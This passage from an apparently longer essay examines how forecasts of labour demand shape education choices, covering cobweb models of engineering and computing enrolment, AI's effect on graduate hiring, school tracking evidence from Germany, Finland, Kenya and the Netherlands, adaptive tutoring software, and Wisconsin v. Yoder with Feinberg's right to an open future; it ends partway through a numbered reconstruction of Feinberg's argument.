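Swings can also occur without a published forecast, if students treat today's salaries as a forecast. In *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), the economist Richard Freeman applied this idea to the American engineering market of 1948 to 1972. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* illustrates it with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumped, but colleges needed about four years to train more, so salaries rose and employers complained of a shortage. When the students attracted by those salaries graduated, people began to complain of a glut.

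Suppose that the starting salary for engineers is $150,000 minus $500 for every thousand new graduates. Students look only at the current salary, and the next cohort has one graduate for every dollar of that salary. The market begins with 80,000 graduates.

| Cohort | Graduates (thousands) | Starting salary on graduation ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 95 |
| 3 | 95 | 102.5 |
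| 4 | 102.5 | 98.75 |

Members of the second cohort enrolled when the starting salary for engineers was $110,000 and graduated into jobs paying $95,000. That lower salary discouraged some students from joining the third cohort, and those who did join earned more than they expected. The market settles at 100,000 graduates and a salary of $100,000, because that is the only salary that attracts the same number of graduates as it takes to produce it.

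Each cohort misses 100,000 by half as much as the one before, in the opposite direction. If one more graduate lowers the salary by $b$ and one more dollar of salary attracts $c$ more students, the distance from the resting point is multiplied by $-bc$ with each cohort. Here $b$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 1, so the swings shrink. If the salary were 220 minus 1.2 times the number of graduates (both in thousands), the resting point would be the same, but a cohort of 80 would be followed by cohorts of 124, 71.2 and 134.56, and the swings would grow.

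*Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, repeated Freeman's analysis of engineering enrolment and extended it to 1986. The extended model tracked enrolment closely. Research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to the incomes of other graduates were among the important influences.

### Students who look ahead

Unlike the others, a student who understood the table would enrol when salaries were low. If enough students did so, the swings would disappear. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) tested a model in which students make some attempt to forecast demand and enrol according to the earnings they expect over a career. The model also counts all the engineers already at work, whereas salaries in the invented example depend only on new graduates. According to the National Academies' summary of the result,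 fewer students enter a cohort when they expect a large stock of engineers when they graduate.

The forward-looking model fitted the American data reasonably well, and enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects. This weakens Freeman's account, though some students may still follow current pay. Enrolment rises with salaries in both models, since a high salary today is often a sign of good prospects. Ryoo and Rosen attributed most booms and busts to unforeseen changes in demand rather than to students' failure to think ahead. They concluded that governments should not subsidise training ahead of demand unless officials know more about the future than students and employers do.

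Employers can also misjudge the future job market. Leonard (1980), in *Wage Expectations in the Labor Market*, examined a yearly survey in which about 170 American companies predicted the starting salaries of new graduates six months ahead. The average error was only about 2%, compared with up to 5% if the firms had assumed no change. But the firms consistently guessed too low, and their forecasts for engineers were the furthest off. They did not make full use of information on engineering enrolments, which was public years in advance. Leonard traced most of the errors to misjudged demand, which students also find hardest to predict.

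### Forecasting when people follow the forecast

The invented market also shows why a forecaster needs to know how many people will follow the forecast. The first cohort has just graduated and the salary is $110,000. If nobody reads the forecast, 110,000 students enrol and the correct prediction for the next salary is $95,000. But if a forecaster publishes that figure and every student acts on it, only 95,000 enrol and the next salary is $102,500.

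A forecast can still come true if it allows for its own effect. Let $F$ be the published salary, $k$ the share of students who follow it, and 110 the salary that guides the rest. The forecast is correct when

$$F = 150 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[kF + (1-k)110\right]$$

The answer is $100,000 when everyone follows the forecast and $98,000 when half do. A single adviser used by a whole state could perhaps estimate $k$ from its own records, but nobody would know it if there were several competing advisers and millions of private conversations with chatbots. The example also makes the forecaster's task easier by assuming the forecaster knows exactly how salaries respond to supply.

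### The computing boom

Companies, officials and campaigners made similar forecasts about programmers. In the late 1990s, technology firms lobbied about unfilled jobs, citing data that Teitelbaum called dubious. They won a threefold increase in visas for skilled foreign workers starting in 2001, the year the industry slumped.

Official projections were better founded but still large. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Workforce* (2014), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the country to need 1.2 million workers in computer occupations between 2012 and 2022, including replacements for people who left. Campaigners used such figures as career advice. Code.org, a nonprofit founded in 2013 to promote computer science in schools, warned that by 2020 there would be a million more computing jobs than computer science students.

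Comparing jobs with students in this way exaggerates the gap, because many programmers studied something else. The National Research Council cited evidence that only a third of people in computer science jobs had a degree in the subject, while more than half of those with a bachelor's degree in it took jobs outside the field. At those rates, computer science graduates would fill about 400,000 of 1.2 million openings, and colleges would have to produce roughly 860,000 graduates in the subject to supply those 400,000. Similarly, *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) found that just 38% of people with a bachelor's degree in engineering said in 2013 that they worked as engineers.

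Many students still responded. The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments, counted more than 170,000 undergraduates majoring in computer science in 2024, over twice as many as in 2014. The campaigns may have contributed, but programmers were also well paid, so students who looked only at salaries would have made the same choice.

By 2025 the job market for programmers had weakened. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1%, about twice the rate for art history graduates. That autumn, most of the computing departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey reported falling undergraduate enrolment.

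Forecasts of shortages continued anyway. In July 2025, *Fueling America's Workforce Pipeline* predicted 1.4 million unfilled jobs in computer science, engineering and other high-tech industries by 2030. The Science Coalition, which represents research universities, published the report and used the figure to argue for more federal research money, much as the NSF's supporters had used theirs. The forecast could still prove right. But universities would gain from the funding even if the forecast were wrong, while students would bear much of the harm.

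### How much of the slump AI explains

Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* cites a 16% fall, relative to other workers, in the employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and clerical work, between 2022 and 2025. Because the fall is relative, it does not mean that 16% of the jobs disappeared. Employment of more experienced workers in those occupations remained stable. One would expect this pattern if AI had taken over the simpler tasks that firms used to give to beginners. The Census Bureau's working paper on new graduates also found a fall in employment among those from the most exposed majors.

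The cobweb model offers a rival explanation. Students who chose computing during the 2021 hiring boom entered the job market around 2025 in a very large cohort, and would have struggled even without chatbots. AI can also hardly account for all of the New York Fed's 6.1%, which came from survey data for 2023, when generative AI had been widely available for only about a year. However, oversupply does not explain why young clerical workers also fared worse, since there was no rush of students into clerical work. In software, AI and oversupply probably both contributed to the problem.

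Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) describes a survey of 30 employers in Britain, run by the careers service Prospects and the Institute of Student Employers. Over the next three years, 53% expected their entry-level hiring to stay about the same and 27% expected it to rise. None foresaw large job losses from AI, and they said that market conditions, reorganisations and tight budgets mattered more than AI.

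Thirty employers are a small sample, and their answers are also forecasts. Leonard's companies misjudged their own market only six months ahead, and these employers were asked to look three years ahead. An employer can also hire fewer beginners because of AI without planning to replace anyone, for instance by not filling posts when people leave. The survey is fair evidence that British firms were not planning mass replacement in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about hiring in 2029, when many of the students then choosing degrees will graduate.

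### Forecasts about AI as career advice

Students are already acting on what they expect AI to do. In a 2026 survey of 3,801 American college students by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 47% had thought "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about changing their major because of AI, and 16% had done so. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports large differences between groups:

| Group | Seriously considered changing major because of AI |
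|---|---|
| Men | 60% |
| Women | 38% |
| Technology students | 70% |
| Health care students | 34% |
| Natural science students | 34% |
| Associate degree students (usually two-year courses) | 56% |
| Bachelor's degree students | 42% |

Technology students were the most likely to think about leaving, yet students who had already switched because of AI were most likely to be in vocational and technology programmes. The same expectation may be leading some people to leave technology and others to enter it, although some of the switchers may have moved from one technology course to another. An adviser who knew only that AI was unsettling students could not have predicted whether they would enter or leave technology. These reasons are also self-reported, and people who change course often have several.

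The British survey found a similar trend. Of its 710 early-career respondents, 13% had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% a year earlier, and another 34% were considering it. The Institute of Student Employers' *Graduates pivot careers due to AI and job automation* (2025) describes a master's student who had wanted to be a translator but was considering consultancy or marketing instead. Nearly a fifth of respondents to that earlier survey had used generative AI for careers advice, and 84% of them found it helpful.

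Here too, students may crowd into the fields they expect to be safe. Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 students at the University of Toronto. Many considered software engineering and web development vulnerable and thought AI research safer, so they took AI courses or planned to specialise in AI at graduate school. One graduate student worried that this rush would leave too many people competing for the same jobs. The researchers recruited through flyers and personal contacts, so the interviews illustrate some students' reasoning without establishing how common it is. Chatbots that favour AI careers would increase the risk of crowding.

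An experiment could separate the effect of a forecast from everything else that influences students' choices. *Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) is a registered trial with a target of 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university. About half will see occupations ranked by their exposure to generative AI and can discuss them with a chatbot that draws on research about AI and jobs. The others will see the same occupations in alphabetical order and talk to a general careers chatbot. The researchers plan to link the students' answers to their courses, majors and later employment. The trial is due to run until 2036 and has no results yet.

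### Radiologists and the length of training

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. An American who entered medical school that autumn would have qualified as a radiologist around 2025, after about nine years of training. Hospitals were then still struggling to fill radiology posts, and training programmes were offering a record number of places.

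Hinton was forecasting what software could do, but a student needs to know how many radiologists hospitals will employ. Hospitals can still need many radiologists when software reads scans well, because radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. If medical students had all followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would have been far worse. But the good job market of 2025 may not last until 2035, when someone who enters medical school in 2026 would qualify. AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2016, and Hinton's forecast may still come true by then.

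Even before AI, it was hard to forecast demand for jobs that require long training. A paper discussed by the National Research Council listed at least ten outside influences on jobs and pay in professions such as science. Only two or three of them, mostly related to the age of the population, could be predicted decades ahead, and new technology was not one of these. In 2007 Teitelbaum said that nobody had been able to forecast demand for highly educated scientists and engineers accurately more than a few years ahead, and that the movement of research jobs to India and China had made it even harder. Rapid progress in AI makes forecasting harder for many more occupations at once. A forecast that was once usable for five years might now be usable for two, which is less time than the four years an engineering degree takes.

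More frequent updates would help students who can still change course, though they would help someone in the third year of a degree less than someone choosing one. The National Research Council's committee thought that regularly revised models would have predicted the poor job market of the 1990s earlier. It recommended giving students broad descriptions of likely careers and of the job market a few years ahead. It also advised the council's sponsor, the NSF, not to produce any official forecasts, partly because the agency's funding might seem to depend on them. The students in Chuan's trial will see rankings based on research from 2025, which will be eleven years old by the time the trial ends unless the researchers replace them.

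## Sorting pupils into school tracks in Germany, Finland and Kenya

American students could ignore forecasts about engineering and computing jobs. Pupils have less freedom under tracking, because the school predicts how far each child's ability will take her and decides what to teach her accordingly. Few schools use jobs forecasts to sort pupils, but economists have followed some tracked pupils into middle age, so tracking provides long-term evidence about early sorting. No such evidence exists yet for adaptive software.

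### Separate schools, classes and programmes

In Germany, children spend four years together in primary school and move at about age ten to one of three kinds of secondary school. *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice* (Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg, 2017) describes how pupils are assigned to these tracks. The primary-school teacher recommends a track. In ten of the sixteen states the parents have the final say, and in the other six a child whose parents disagree needs the required marks or has to pass a test. Only about 2% of pupils switch tracks during the next five years. By the ninth grade, when pupils are about fifteen, the three groups are receiving very different educations.

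| Ninth grade | Low track | Medium track | High track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons per week | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Second and third foreign languages | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Natural and computer science | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Vocational subjects | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pupils with fewer than 25 books at home | 40% | 23% | 5% |

In German lessons, low-track pupils practise writing CVs and filling in forms, while high-track pupils interpret historical documents and do creative writing. The high track leads to university, and the middle and low tracks lead to apprenticeships.

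In a milder form of tracking, pupils attend the same school but sit in different classes for some or all lessons. Many countries also divide pupils between vocational and general programmes, often at fifteen or sixteen. A vocational programme prepares pupils for a particular kind of work, so it depends on a guess about the labour market as well as about the pupil. The German low track is partly vocational, so the guess about work comes unusually early.

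Supporters of tracking argue that when pupils are at a similar level, a teacher can teach them all without boring the fastest or losing the slowest. Opponents fear that weaker pupils, who are often poorer, will fall further behind in slower classes. Both may be right, and which effect is larger depends partly on how classmates affect each other's learning. If everyone learns more among strong classmates, separating pupils helps the strong at the expense of the weak, unless lessons better suited to the weaker pupils make up for their loss.

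### Early and late tracking across countries

Comparing test scores in tracked and untracked countries is misleading, because the countries differ in many other ways. Hanushek and Wößmann (2005), in *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?*, used each country's primary schools as a baseline. No country sorts children into different schools in the early primary grades, so they could ask how much the spread of scores changed between the fourth grade and the middle of secondary school, and whether it changed differently in countries that tracked early. Their regression has the form

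$$I_{\text{late}} = a + b\,I_{\text{early}} + \gamma T$$

where $I$ is the spread of scores within a country, measured by the standard deviation, and $T$ is 1 for countries that track early and 0 for the rest. The number of interest is $\gamma$, the extra inequality that goes with early tracking.

One comparison used reading tests from 18 countries, half of which tracked pupils by age fifteen. Inequality among fifteen-year-olds was similar in both groups, but the tracking countries had started with unusually even scores in primary school. Once the regression accounted for this, early tracking was clearly associated with greater inequality. For a country with an average spread of scores in primary school, the estimate implies a spread about 6% wider at fifteen under early tracking. The four countries where inequality grew most (Germany, Greece, the Czech Republic and Italy) all tracked early.

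The result was less consistent across other tests. Hanushek and Wößmann made eight such comparisons, with between 18 and 26 countries in each. Seven pointed towards more inequality under early tracking, but only four of those results were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. The exception, also a reading comparison, casts some doubt on the main result because it differed mainly in using an earlier round of the same test for fifteen-year-olds. Early tracking brought no reliable gain in average scores to offset the inequality. Scores were lower in reading and slightly lower in mathematics, with mixed results in science. In the main reading comparison, even the strongest pupils did worse under early tracking, though the weakest lost about twice as much.

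With so few countries in the comparison, a handful of unusual school systems can determine the result. Dustmann and colleagues cite the economist Waldinger, who argued that the findings depend on which countries count as tracked. Hanushek and Wößmann called their own results preliminary.

Later research has mostly supported them. Terrin and Triventi pooled 53 studies in their 2023 meta-analysis, *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality*, and found that, on average, tracking had no significant effect on achievement and modestly increased inequality. Their average covers both separate schools and separate classes, in very different systems, so it is a better guide to tracking in general than to any particular school.

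### Finland's move to comprehensive schools

Before the 1970s, Finnish children could apply at eleven for general secondary school. *Education policy and intergenerational income mobility* (Pekkarinen, Uusitalo and Pekkala, 2006) explains that an entrance exam counted for half of the decision, and a teacher's assessment and school marks for the rest. Roughly half the children got in. The others stayed in primary school and then usually attended "civic schools", which taught practical skills for low-skilled work and gave no right to attend upper secondary school or university.

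Between 1972 and 1977, Finland's government replaced both tracks with a single comprehensive school and moved the choice between academic and vocational education to age sixteen. One motive was equal opportunity. Pekkarinen and colleagues thought the changing economy probably mattered more, since small farms and forestry needed fewer unskilled workers and industry needed more skilled ones. So an expected change in demand for labour helped persuade the state to sort children later.

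The reform began in Lapland and reached Helsinki last, so researchers could compare pupils of the same age in regions that had switched and regions that had not. Pekkarinen, Uusitalo and Kerr (2009), in *School tracking and intergenerational income mobility*, measured how closely the incomes of men born between 1960 and 1966 followed their fathers'. The elasticity, which is the percentage by which a son's income is higher when his father's is 1% higher, fell from 0.30 to 0.23 after the reform. A man whose father earned twice as much as another man's father could expect to earn about 23% more than that man before the reform, and about 17% more after it.

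The more recent *Re-evaluating the effect of the Finnish comprehensive school reform on intergenerational mobility*, by Albanese, Heikkuri and Lombardi, finds an effect in the same direction but much smaller. The older statistical method sometimes treated regions that had already reformed as if they were unreformed. Suppose the reform raises some outcome by one point for the first children it reaches in a region and by three points for later ones. When Helsinki reforms, its outcome rises by one point. In the same period, the gain in Lapland, which reformed earlier, grows from one point to three, so its outcome rises by two. A researcher who uses Lapland as the benchmark will conclude that the reform lowered Helsinki's outcome by one point, although it helped both regions.

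Albanese and colleagues used a method that avoids such comparisons, and their data covered the whole population instead of a 10% sample, with incomes up to 2022. They found that the elasticity fell by 0.022 to 0.030, less than half the earlier estimate. If the elasticity started at 0.30, a fall of 0.03 would reduce the advantage of the richer man's son from about 23% to 21%. When they left out Helsinki, which differed most from the regions that reformed first, the effect on incomes was even smaller and at best weakly significant. They also found that the reform raised the share of women who earned a degree or other tertiary qualification by two or three percentage points, while the gain for men was smaller and less certain. The gains went mainly to children whose fathers had no secondary qualification.

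These numbers reflect more than the change in the age of sorting. The new schools also taught everybody more mathematics and science and at least one foreign language, and municipalities took over most private secondary schools. Some sorting also continued, because the comprehensive schools kept ability groups in mathematics and languages until 1985. If a pupil who would once have gone to civic school gained from the reform, we can't tell whether it was because nobody sorted her at eleven or because she now learned a language and more algebra. The reform does show that Finland could postpone selection without obvious harm, which matches the wider evidence. Pekkarinen's 2014 review, *School tracking and intergenerational social mobility*, found no sign that countries had to give up efficiency for equality when they sorted pupils later.

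### A randomised trial in Kenya

The best evidence for tracking comes from an experiment that began in western Kenya in 2005, described in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2010). Kenya had recently abolished fees for primary school, and first-grade classes now mixed children of very different ages and preparation. A programme paid for an extra teacher at 121 schools that had a single first-grade class, so that each could split the class in two. In 60 schools, chosen at random, the half with higher marks went into one class and the rest into the other. The remaining 61 schools divided their pupils by lottery. A lottery also decided which teacher took which class.

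After 18 months, pupils in the tracking schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chance could just about explain this raw difference, but when the researchers adjusted for pupils' starting marks and other characteristics, it rose to 0.18 and had firmer statistical support. Pupils in the lower half gained nearly as much as those in the upper half. A year after the programme ended, when most pupils were back in mixed classes, the tracking schools were still 0.16 standard deviations ahead.

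Duflo and colleagues explain the result with a model of what a pupil learns:

$$y = x + f(\bar{x}) + g(e)\,h(|x^* - x|) + u$$

Here $y$ is the pupil's final score, $x$ her starting score, $\bar{x}$ the average of her classmates and $e$ the teacher's effort. The teacher pitches the lessons at level $x^*$, and $u$ is chance. Stronger classmates and greater effort both raise the final score. The function $h$ shrinks as the lessons move away from the pupil's level, and it reaches zero when they are too far above or below it to help her.

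Kenyan teachers had reason to aim their lessons high, because schools there are judged mainly on an exam at the end of primary school that many weaker pupils never sit. In a simple example, ten pupils have starting scores from 1 to 10, and a lesson reaches only pupils within three points of the level it is aimed at. If the teacher of the mixed class aims at 8, pupils 1 to 4 learn nothing from the lessons. If the class is split by score, one teacher can aim at 4 and the other at 9, and the lessons reach every pupil. Pupil 2 has weaker classmates than before but can now follow the lesson.

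The trial supports both parts of this explanation. In the schools that assigned pupils by lottery, those who got stronger classmates learned more, so losing those classmates should have hurt the lower half. Yet a pupil near the middle did about as well at the bottom of the upper class as at the top of the lower one, although the classmates' starting marks differed by 1.6 standard deviations. Better-fitting lessons seem to have made up for weaker classmates. The researchers had no direct record of what teachers taught, but in mathematics the lower classes gained most on the easiest skills and the upper classes on harder ones, as one would expect if teachers had adjusted the level of their lessons.

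The benefit for weaker pupils depended on who taught them. The extra teachers worked on short contracts and had good reason to impress. The regular teachers were civil servants with secure jobs. During unannounced visits, the contract teachers were in class and teaching 74% of the time, compared with 45% for the civil servants. Civil servants taught more than usual only when they were given the stronger class. Low-scoring pupils with a civil-service teacher gained nothing from tracking.

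Duflo and colleagues warn that tracking could hurt weaker pupils if schools gave the best teachers to the strongest classes, which the lottery prevented. They also doubt that their results apply directly to rich countries, where pupils in a class often differ less and teachers are absent less often. But they cite some supporting evidence from the United States, where Figlio and Page compared similar pupils in schools with and without tracking and found no evidence that tracking harmed the lower achievers.

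### German pupils near the boundary

German tracking lasts longer and separates children much more completely than the Kenyan trial did, so a teacher's misjudgment of a child at ten might be expected to harm her throughout her career. Dustmann and colleagues tested this by comparing children born in June and July. Those born in July usually started school a year later, which made them among the oldest in their class when teachers recommended tracks. In recent data from Bavaria and Hesse, July-born pupils were 5.2 percentage points more likely than June-born pupils to be in the high track at fourteen, and 4.2 points less likely to be in the low track. The two groups should have had the same potential on average, so the difference in their tracks was largely a matter of chance.

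The accident of birth month had no visible effect on adult careers. The researchers compared the earnings of West German men born between 1961 and 1976 from age thirty, allowing for the later start to work of those born in July. Wages, unemployment and the share in white-collar jobs were almost identical. The estimated effect of a higher first track on wages ranged from a loss of 2.5% to a gain of 0.9%, depending on the method. The margin of error still allows a gain of up to about 7%, which would matter to the person concerned but is far below the raw gaps between graduates of different tracks, which are 16% between low and medium and 23% between medium and high.

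Many pupils had changed course after the ninth or tenth grade, when the system makes it easier. Good pupils from medium-track schools can move to an ordinary high-track school or to a specialised one, which focuses on a field such as business or health and also leads to university. The July advantage was 5.2 points in attending the high track but only 2 points in finishing an ordinary high-track school, and it disappeared once the researchers included the specialised schools. Some high-track pupils moved the other way by not going on to university. German universities had to admit applicants mainly by their marks and disregard their school's reputation, so a late switcher's first track did not count against her.

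Late switching between tracks may explain part of the apparent conflict with Hanushek and Wößmann. Their secondary-school tests took place at fourteen or fifteen, before most of the switching in Germany. Gaps in scores can widen while pupils are in separate tracks, and some pupils can still recover afterwards.

But the German study covers only children whose date of birth could affect which track they entered, and these were children whose parents and teachers were unsure where to place them. It can't show what happens to a child whom everyone confidently underestimates at ten. It also compares tracks within a tracked system, so it doesn't test whether all of these children would have done better in comprehensive schools.

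The German result may not apply in other countries. *The long-run effects of secondary school track assignment* (2019) examined the Dutch system, which had four tracks, and followed people up to age 42. At the boundary between the two lowest tracks, attending the higher one added about a year and a half of schooling and raised wages by around 15%. At the boundary between the two highest, it added as much schooling and raised wages by 3% to 7%. At the boundary between the two middle tracks, it added no schooling and lowered wages by about 12%. The first placement therefore mattered in the Netherlands, and a parent who always pushed for the higher track would sometimes have made a mistake. The researchers attribute part of these effects to pupils' motivation and their later choice of study.

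### Specific and general skills

Vocational programmes carry a different risk, because a pupil can be well placed for her ability and still learn a trade that later declines. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) uses surveys from 11 countries to compare the employment of people with vocational and general education at different ages. Vocational education helped people into work when they were young, but the advantage faded with age and eventually became a disadvantage, especially in countries with many apprenticeships. This is probably because job-specific skills are useful immediately but harder to adapt when technology changes.

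Silliman and Virtanen reached a more favourable conclusion in *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education* (2022). Finland admits pupils to upper secondary programmes through a central system with cut-off scores. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a later difference in their incomes probably comes from the programme. Those who got into a vocational programme earned more, and the advantage had not faded by their mid-thirties. It was larger for applicants who had shown more interest in vocational education. The researchers also calculated that vocational admission was unlikely to reduce earnings over a whole career.

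The Finnish study is better at isolating the effect of the programme. The survey comparison is between people of different generations, and different kinds of people may have chosen vocational schools in each. But both findings could be true, because the losses that Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues describe come late in working life, and the Finnish applicants had not reached that age.

The financial return to vocational training can depend heavily on when the skill loses its value. In an invented example, a vocational graduate earns €2,000 a year more than a general graduate from age 20 to 45, then €3,000 a year less until 65. The vocational graduate earns €10,000 less in total. But money that arrives earlier is worth more, and if future income counts for 3% less with each year of delay, the vocational course comes out about €13,500 ahead. If technology changes sooner and the turning point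 comes at 35, the vocational course comes out about €13,900 behind at the same discount rate. A researcher who followed the graduates only to 35 would see the same advantage in both cases.

Both studies describe people who trained before generative AI, so they don't show where the turning point lies for a pupil who chooses a course in 2026. General education gives a child some protection if the forecast of demand is wrong, and it leaves more of the child's future open. But for the Finnish applicants who wanted a vocational place and narrowly missed it, general education meant lower income for at least the first part of their careers.

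### When a wrong placement does lasting harm

Sorting children at a young age does not always harm them. The Kenyan pupils were in first grade, younger than any of the Europeans, and those in the lower half still benefited on average. Hanushek and Wößmann found that early tracking was associated with more inequality, but found no consistent pattern in the exact age at which it began. Age seems to matter mainly because schools know less about a young child and have more time to act on a mistaken judgment.

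Mistakes are common even when schools use tests. In the Kenyan schools, the correlation between the marks used for sorting and the final test was a little under 0.5, so the early marks accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in later scores. German teachers saw their pupils every day for years, and a difference of a few weeks in birth date could still tip their judgement. A rough estimate of the harm from such errors is

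$$\text{expected loss} = p \times c \times t$$

where $p$ is the chance of a wrong placement, $c$ its cost per year and $t$ the number of years before somebody corrects it. Better tests reduce only $p$. In Kenya $p$ may have been large, but a pupil near the middle did equally well in either class, so $c$ was close to zero for her, and the separation lasted only 18 months. In Germany $t$ was at least five years, and many pupils near the boundary then found a way back. Finnish civic schools had offered no direct route to university, which may help to explain why abolishing them affected the link between fathers' and sons' incomes. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the three countries differed in much else.

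The chance to switch tracks later helps only the pupils who use it. The German averages do not show whether poor pupils were as likely to switch as rich pupils with the same marks. If they were not, an average effect near zero could hide a loss for some pupils and a gain for others.

The harm from tracking also depends on the purpose of the lessons. The Kenyan lower classes could cover the ordinary curriculum more slowly, starting from what the children already knew. Some lessons in the German low track instead prepare pupils for the future their teachers expect them to have. Practice with application forms is useful to a fifteen-year-old who is about to look for an apprenticeship, but a classmate with a talent for languages gets no second foreign language in which to show it. Such a placement can make its own forecast come true, because the pupil isn't taught the subjects she would need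 to prove it wrong. It also makes switching tracks harder, since she has to catch up on material her old school never taught.

### Adaptive software as a form of tracking

Software that adjusts the difficulty and pace of lessons also sorts pupils, in many small steps instead of one large one. When it keeps to a common curriculum, it resembles the Kenyan classes, and the trial is a reason to expect some benefit. But judging by the model, better-fitting exercises may not make up for the loss of a teacher's effort if a school leaves its weakest pupils alone with the software and assigns its best teachers to the rest.

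The clearest advantage of AI systems over school tracking is that they can reassign pupils faster. A German pupil in the wrong school may wait five years for a realistic chance to move, while an AI system can change a pupil's level overnight. In the formula, $t$ could fall from years to days.

That holds more for the difficulty of an exercise than for the direction of a pupil's education. Hanna's invented tutor could give her harder dosage problems tomorrow if today's were too easy, but it could not give her back the two years of art lessons she missed. Re-sorting her daily would not fill the gap that dropping art left in her profile. The same can happen within a subject, since a program that sets a pupil only easy fractions will collect little evidence of how well she could do harder ones.

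A supplier could deal with part of this problem by experiment. Dustmann and colleagues needed chance differences in birth dates and decades of social-security records to learn how the first track affected pupils near a boundary. Software could give a small random share of such pupils the harder material for a few weeks and compare their progress with the others'. Within a term, this would reveal errors in the level of teaching. The effects on careers would still take decades to appear, and parents would reasonably want to know that the trial was under way.

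Parents may not know about a program's ordinary sorting either. A German family receives a recommendation when the child is ten and in most states can overrule it. Kenyan parents could ask the school to move their child, though only a handful did. If a program has kept a pupil on easier material since September without notice, her marks may be the same as before and there may be no decision to appeal. Her school could tell the family what level she is working at, which topics she has not been offered and how to request them. A teacher could also review the placement with her at the end of each term.

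## Amish schooling and the child's right to an open future

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with three Amish fathers who claimed the right to end their children's formal schooling at fourteen or fifteen. The Amish are a Christian group who live apart from modern society and mostly farm for a living, and the fathers expected their children to do the same. The fathers and the judges both relied on a prediction of how the children would live, though nobody in the case used a jobs forecast. The case became a standard example for philosophers who ask how far adults may fit a child for one particular life.

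### Wisconsin v. Yoder

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy, fourteen, left school after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. The Amish accepted eight years of school because their children needed to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition and worldly success. It also took adolescents away from home in the years when they would otherwise learn farm and household work and prepare for adult baptism. The fathers' lawyer suggested a compromise already used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers had three hours of classes a week and otherwise did supervised work at home. The state superintendent refused, saying it was not an equivalent education.

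Because the fathers had a sincere religious claim, the U.S. Supreme Court required Wisconsin to give an unusually strong reason to override it. The State argued that schooling produces capable citizens and adults who can support themselves. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted both aims but thought that another year or two of school would do little for either, since the Amish were law-abiding and took no public welfare. Expert witnesses had testified that education should be judged by how well it prepares a child for life. Burger wrote that more schooling might be necessary for life in modern society, but not for life in a "separated agrarian community". His argument therefore depended on the children staying in that community as adults.

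Wisconsin replied that some Amish children would leave the community and find themselves badly prepared. Burger called this "highly speculative". He said there was no specific evidence of how many people left, and he expected those who did to find work because they were practical and reliable. But Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, pointed to evidence in the record that many children left when they came of age. Justice William Douglas cited a rate of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. A 1968 survey counted 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin. At the Pennsylvania rate, about 77 of them would have left. The true number could have been much lower, since losses varied a great deal between districts, but leaving was a realistic possibility.

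Even a low rate of leaving the community would have been difficult to interpret, because a girl who stops school at fourteen has fewer ways to earn a living outside it and so has a reason to stay. The prediction that she will live as an Amish farmer can then be self-fulfilling. Burger required the State to show that leaving school early would harm the children. He could instead have put the burden of proof on the parents, who were limiting the children's options.

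Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the majority had treated the case as a contest between parents and the State. He agreed with the ruling for Frieda's father because she had testified that her religion was her only reason for leaving school. Barbara and Vernon had not testified, and Douglas wanted new hearings to find out what they thought, since a child might hope to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer". The majority answered that nobody had alleged a conflict between these parents and their children, and it left open what a court should do if there were one. In 1989 the United Nations adopted a convention that gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not.

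Asking Frieda Yoder for her view was better than not asking, though her upbringing had prepared her to give the answer she gave. The ruling in Wisconsin v. Yoder is narrow. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a secular objection to modern life, like Henry Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not have justified an exemption from compulsory schooling, and that probably few other groups could match the Amish's three-century record. A ministry or software company that ended a pupil's art lessons because of a jobs forecast could not rely on his argument.

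### Feinberg's rights in trust

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the case in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, belong to adults and children alike. Others, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, require a capacity for choice that young children lack. Feinberg held that children have these rights in trust, meaning that they can't use them yet but other people can violate them in advance. For example, a two-month-old baby can't walk down a pavement, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate the baby's right to do so later. Feinberg called these rights together the right to an open future.

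Feinberg did not set out his argument in numbered steps. The philosopher Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy rights protect certain choices, such as the choice of a religion.
2. Nobody else may make a protected choice for the person who holds the right, unless there is a very strong justification.
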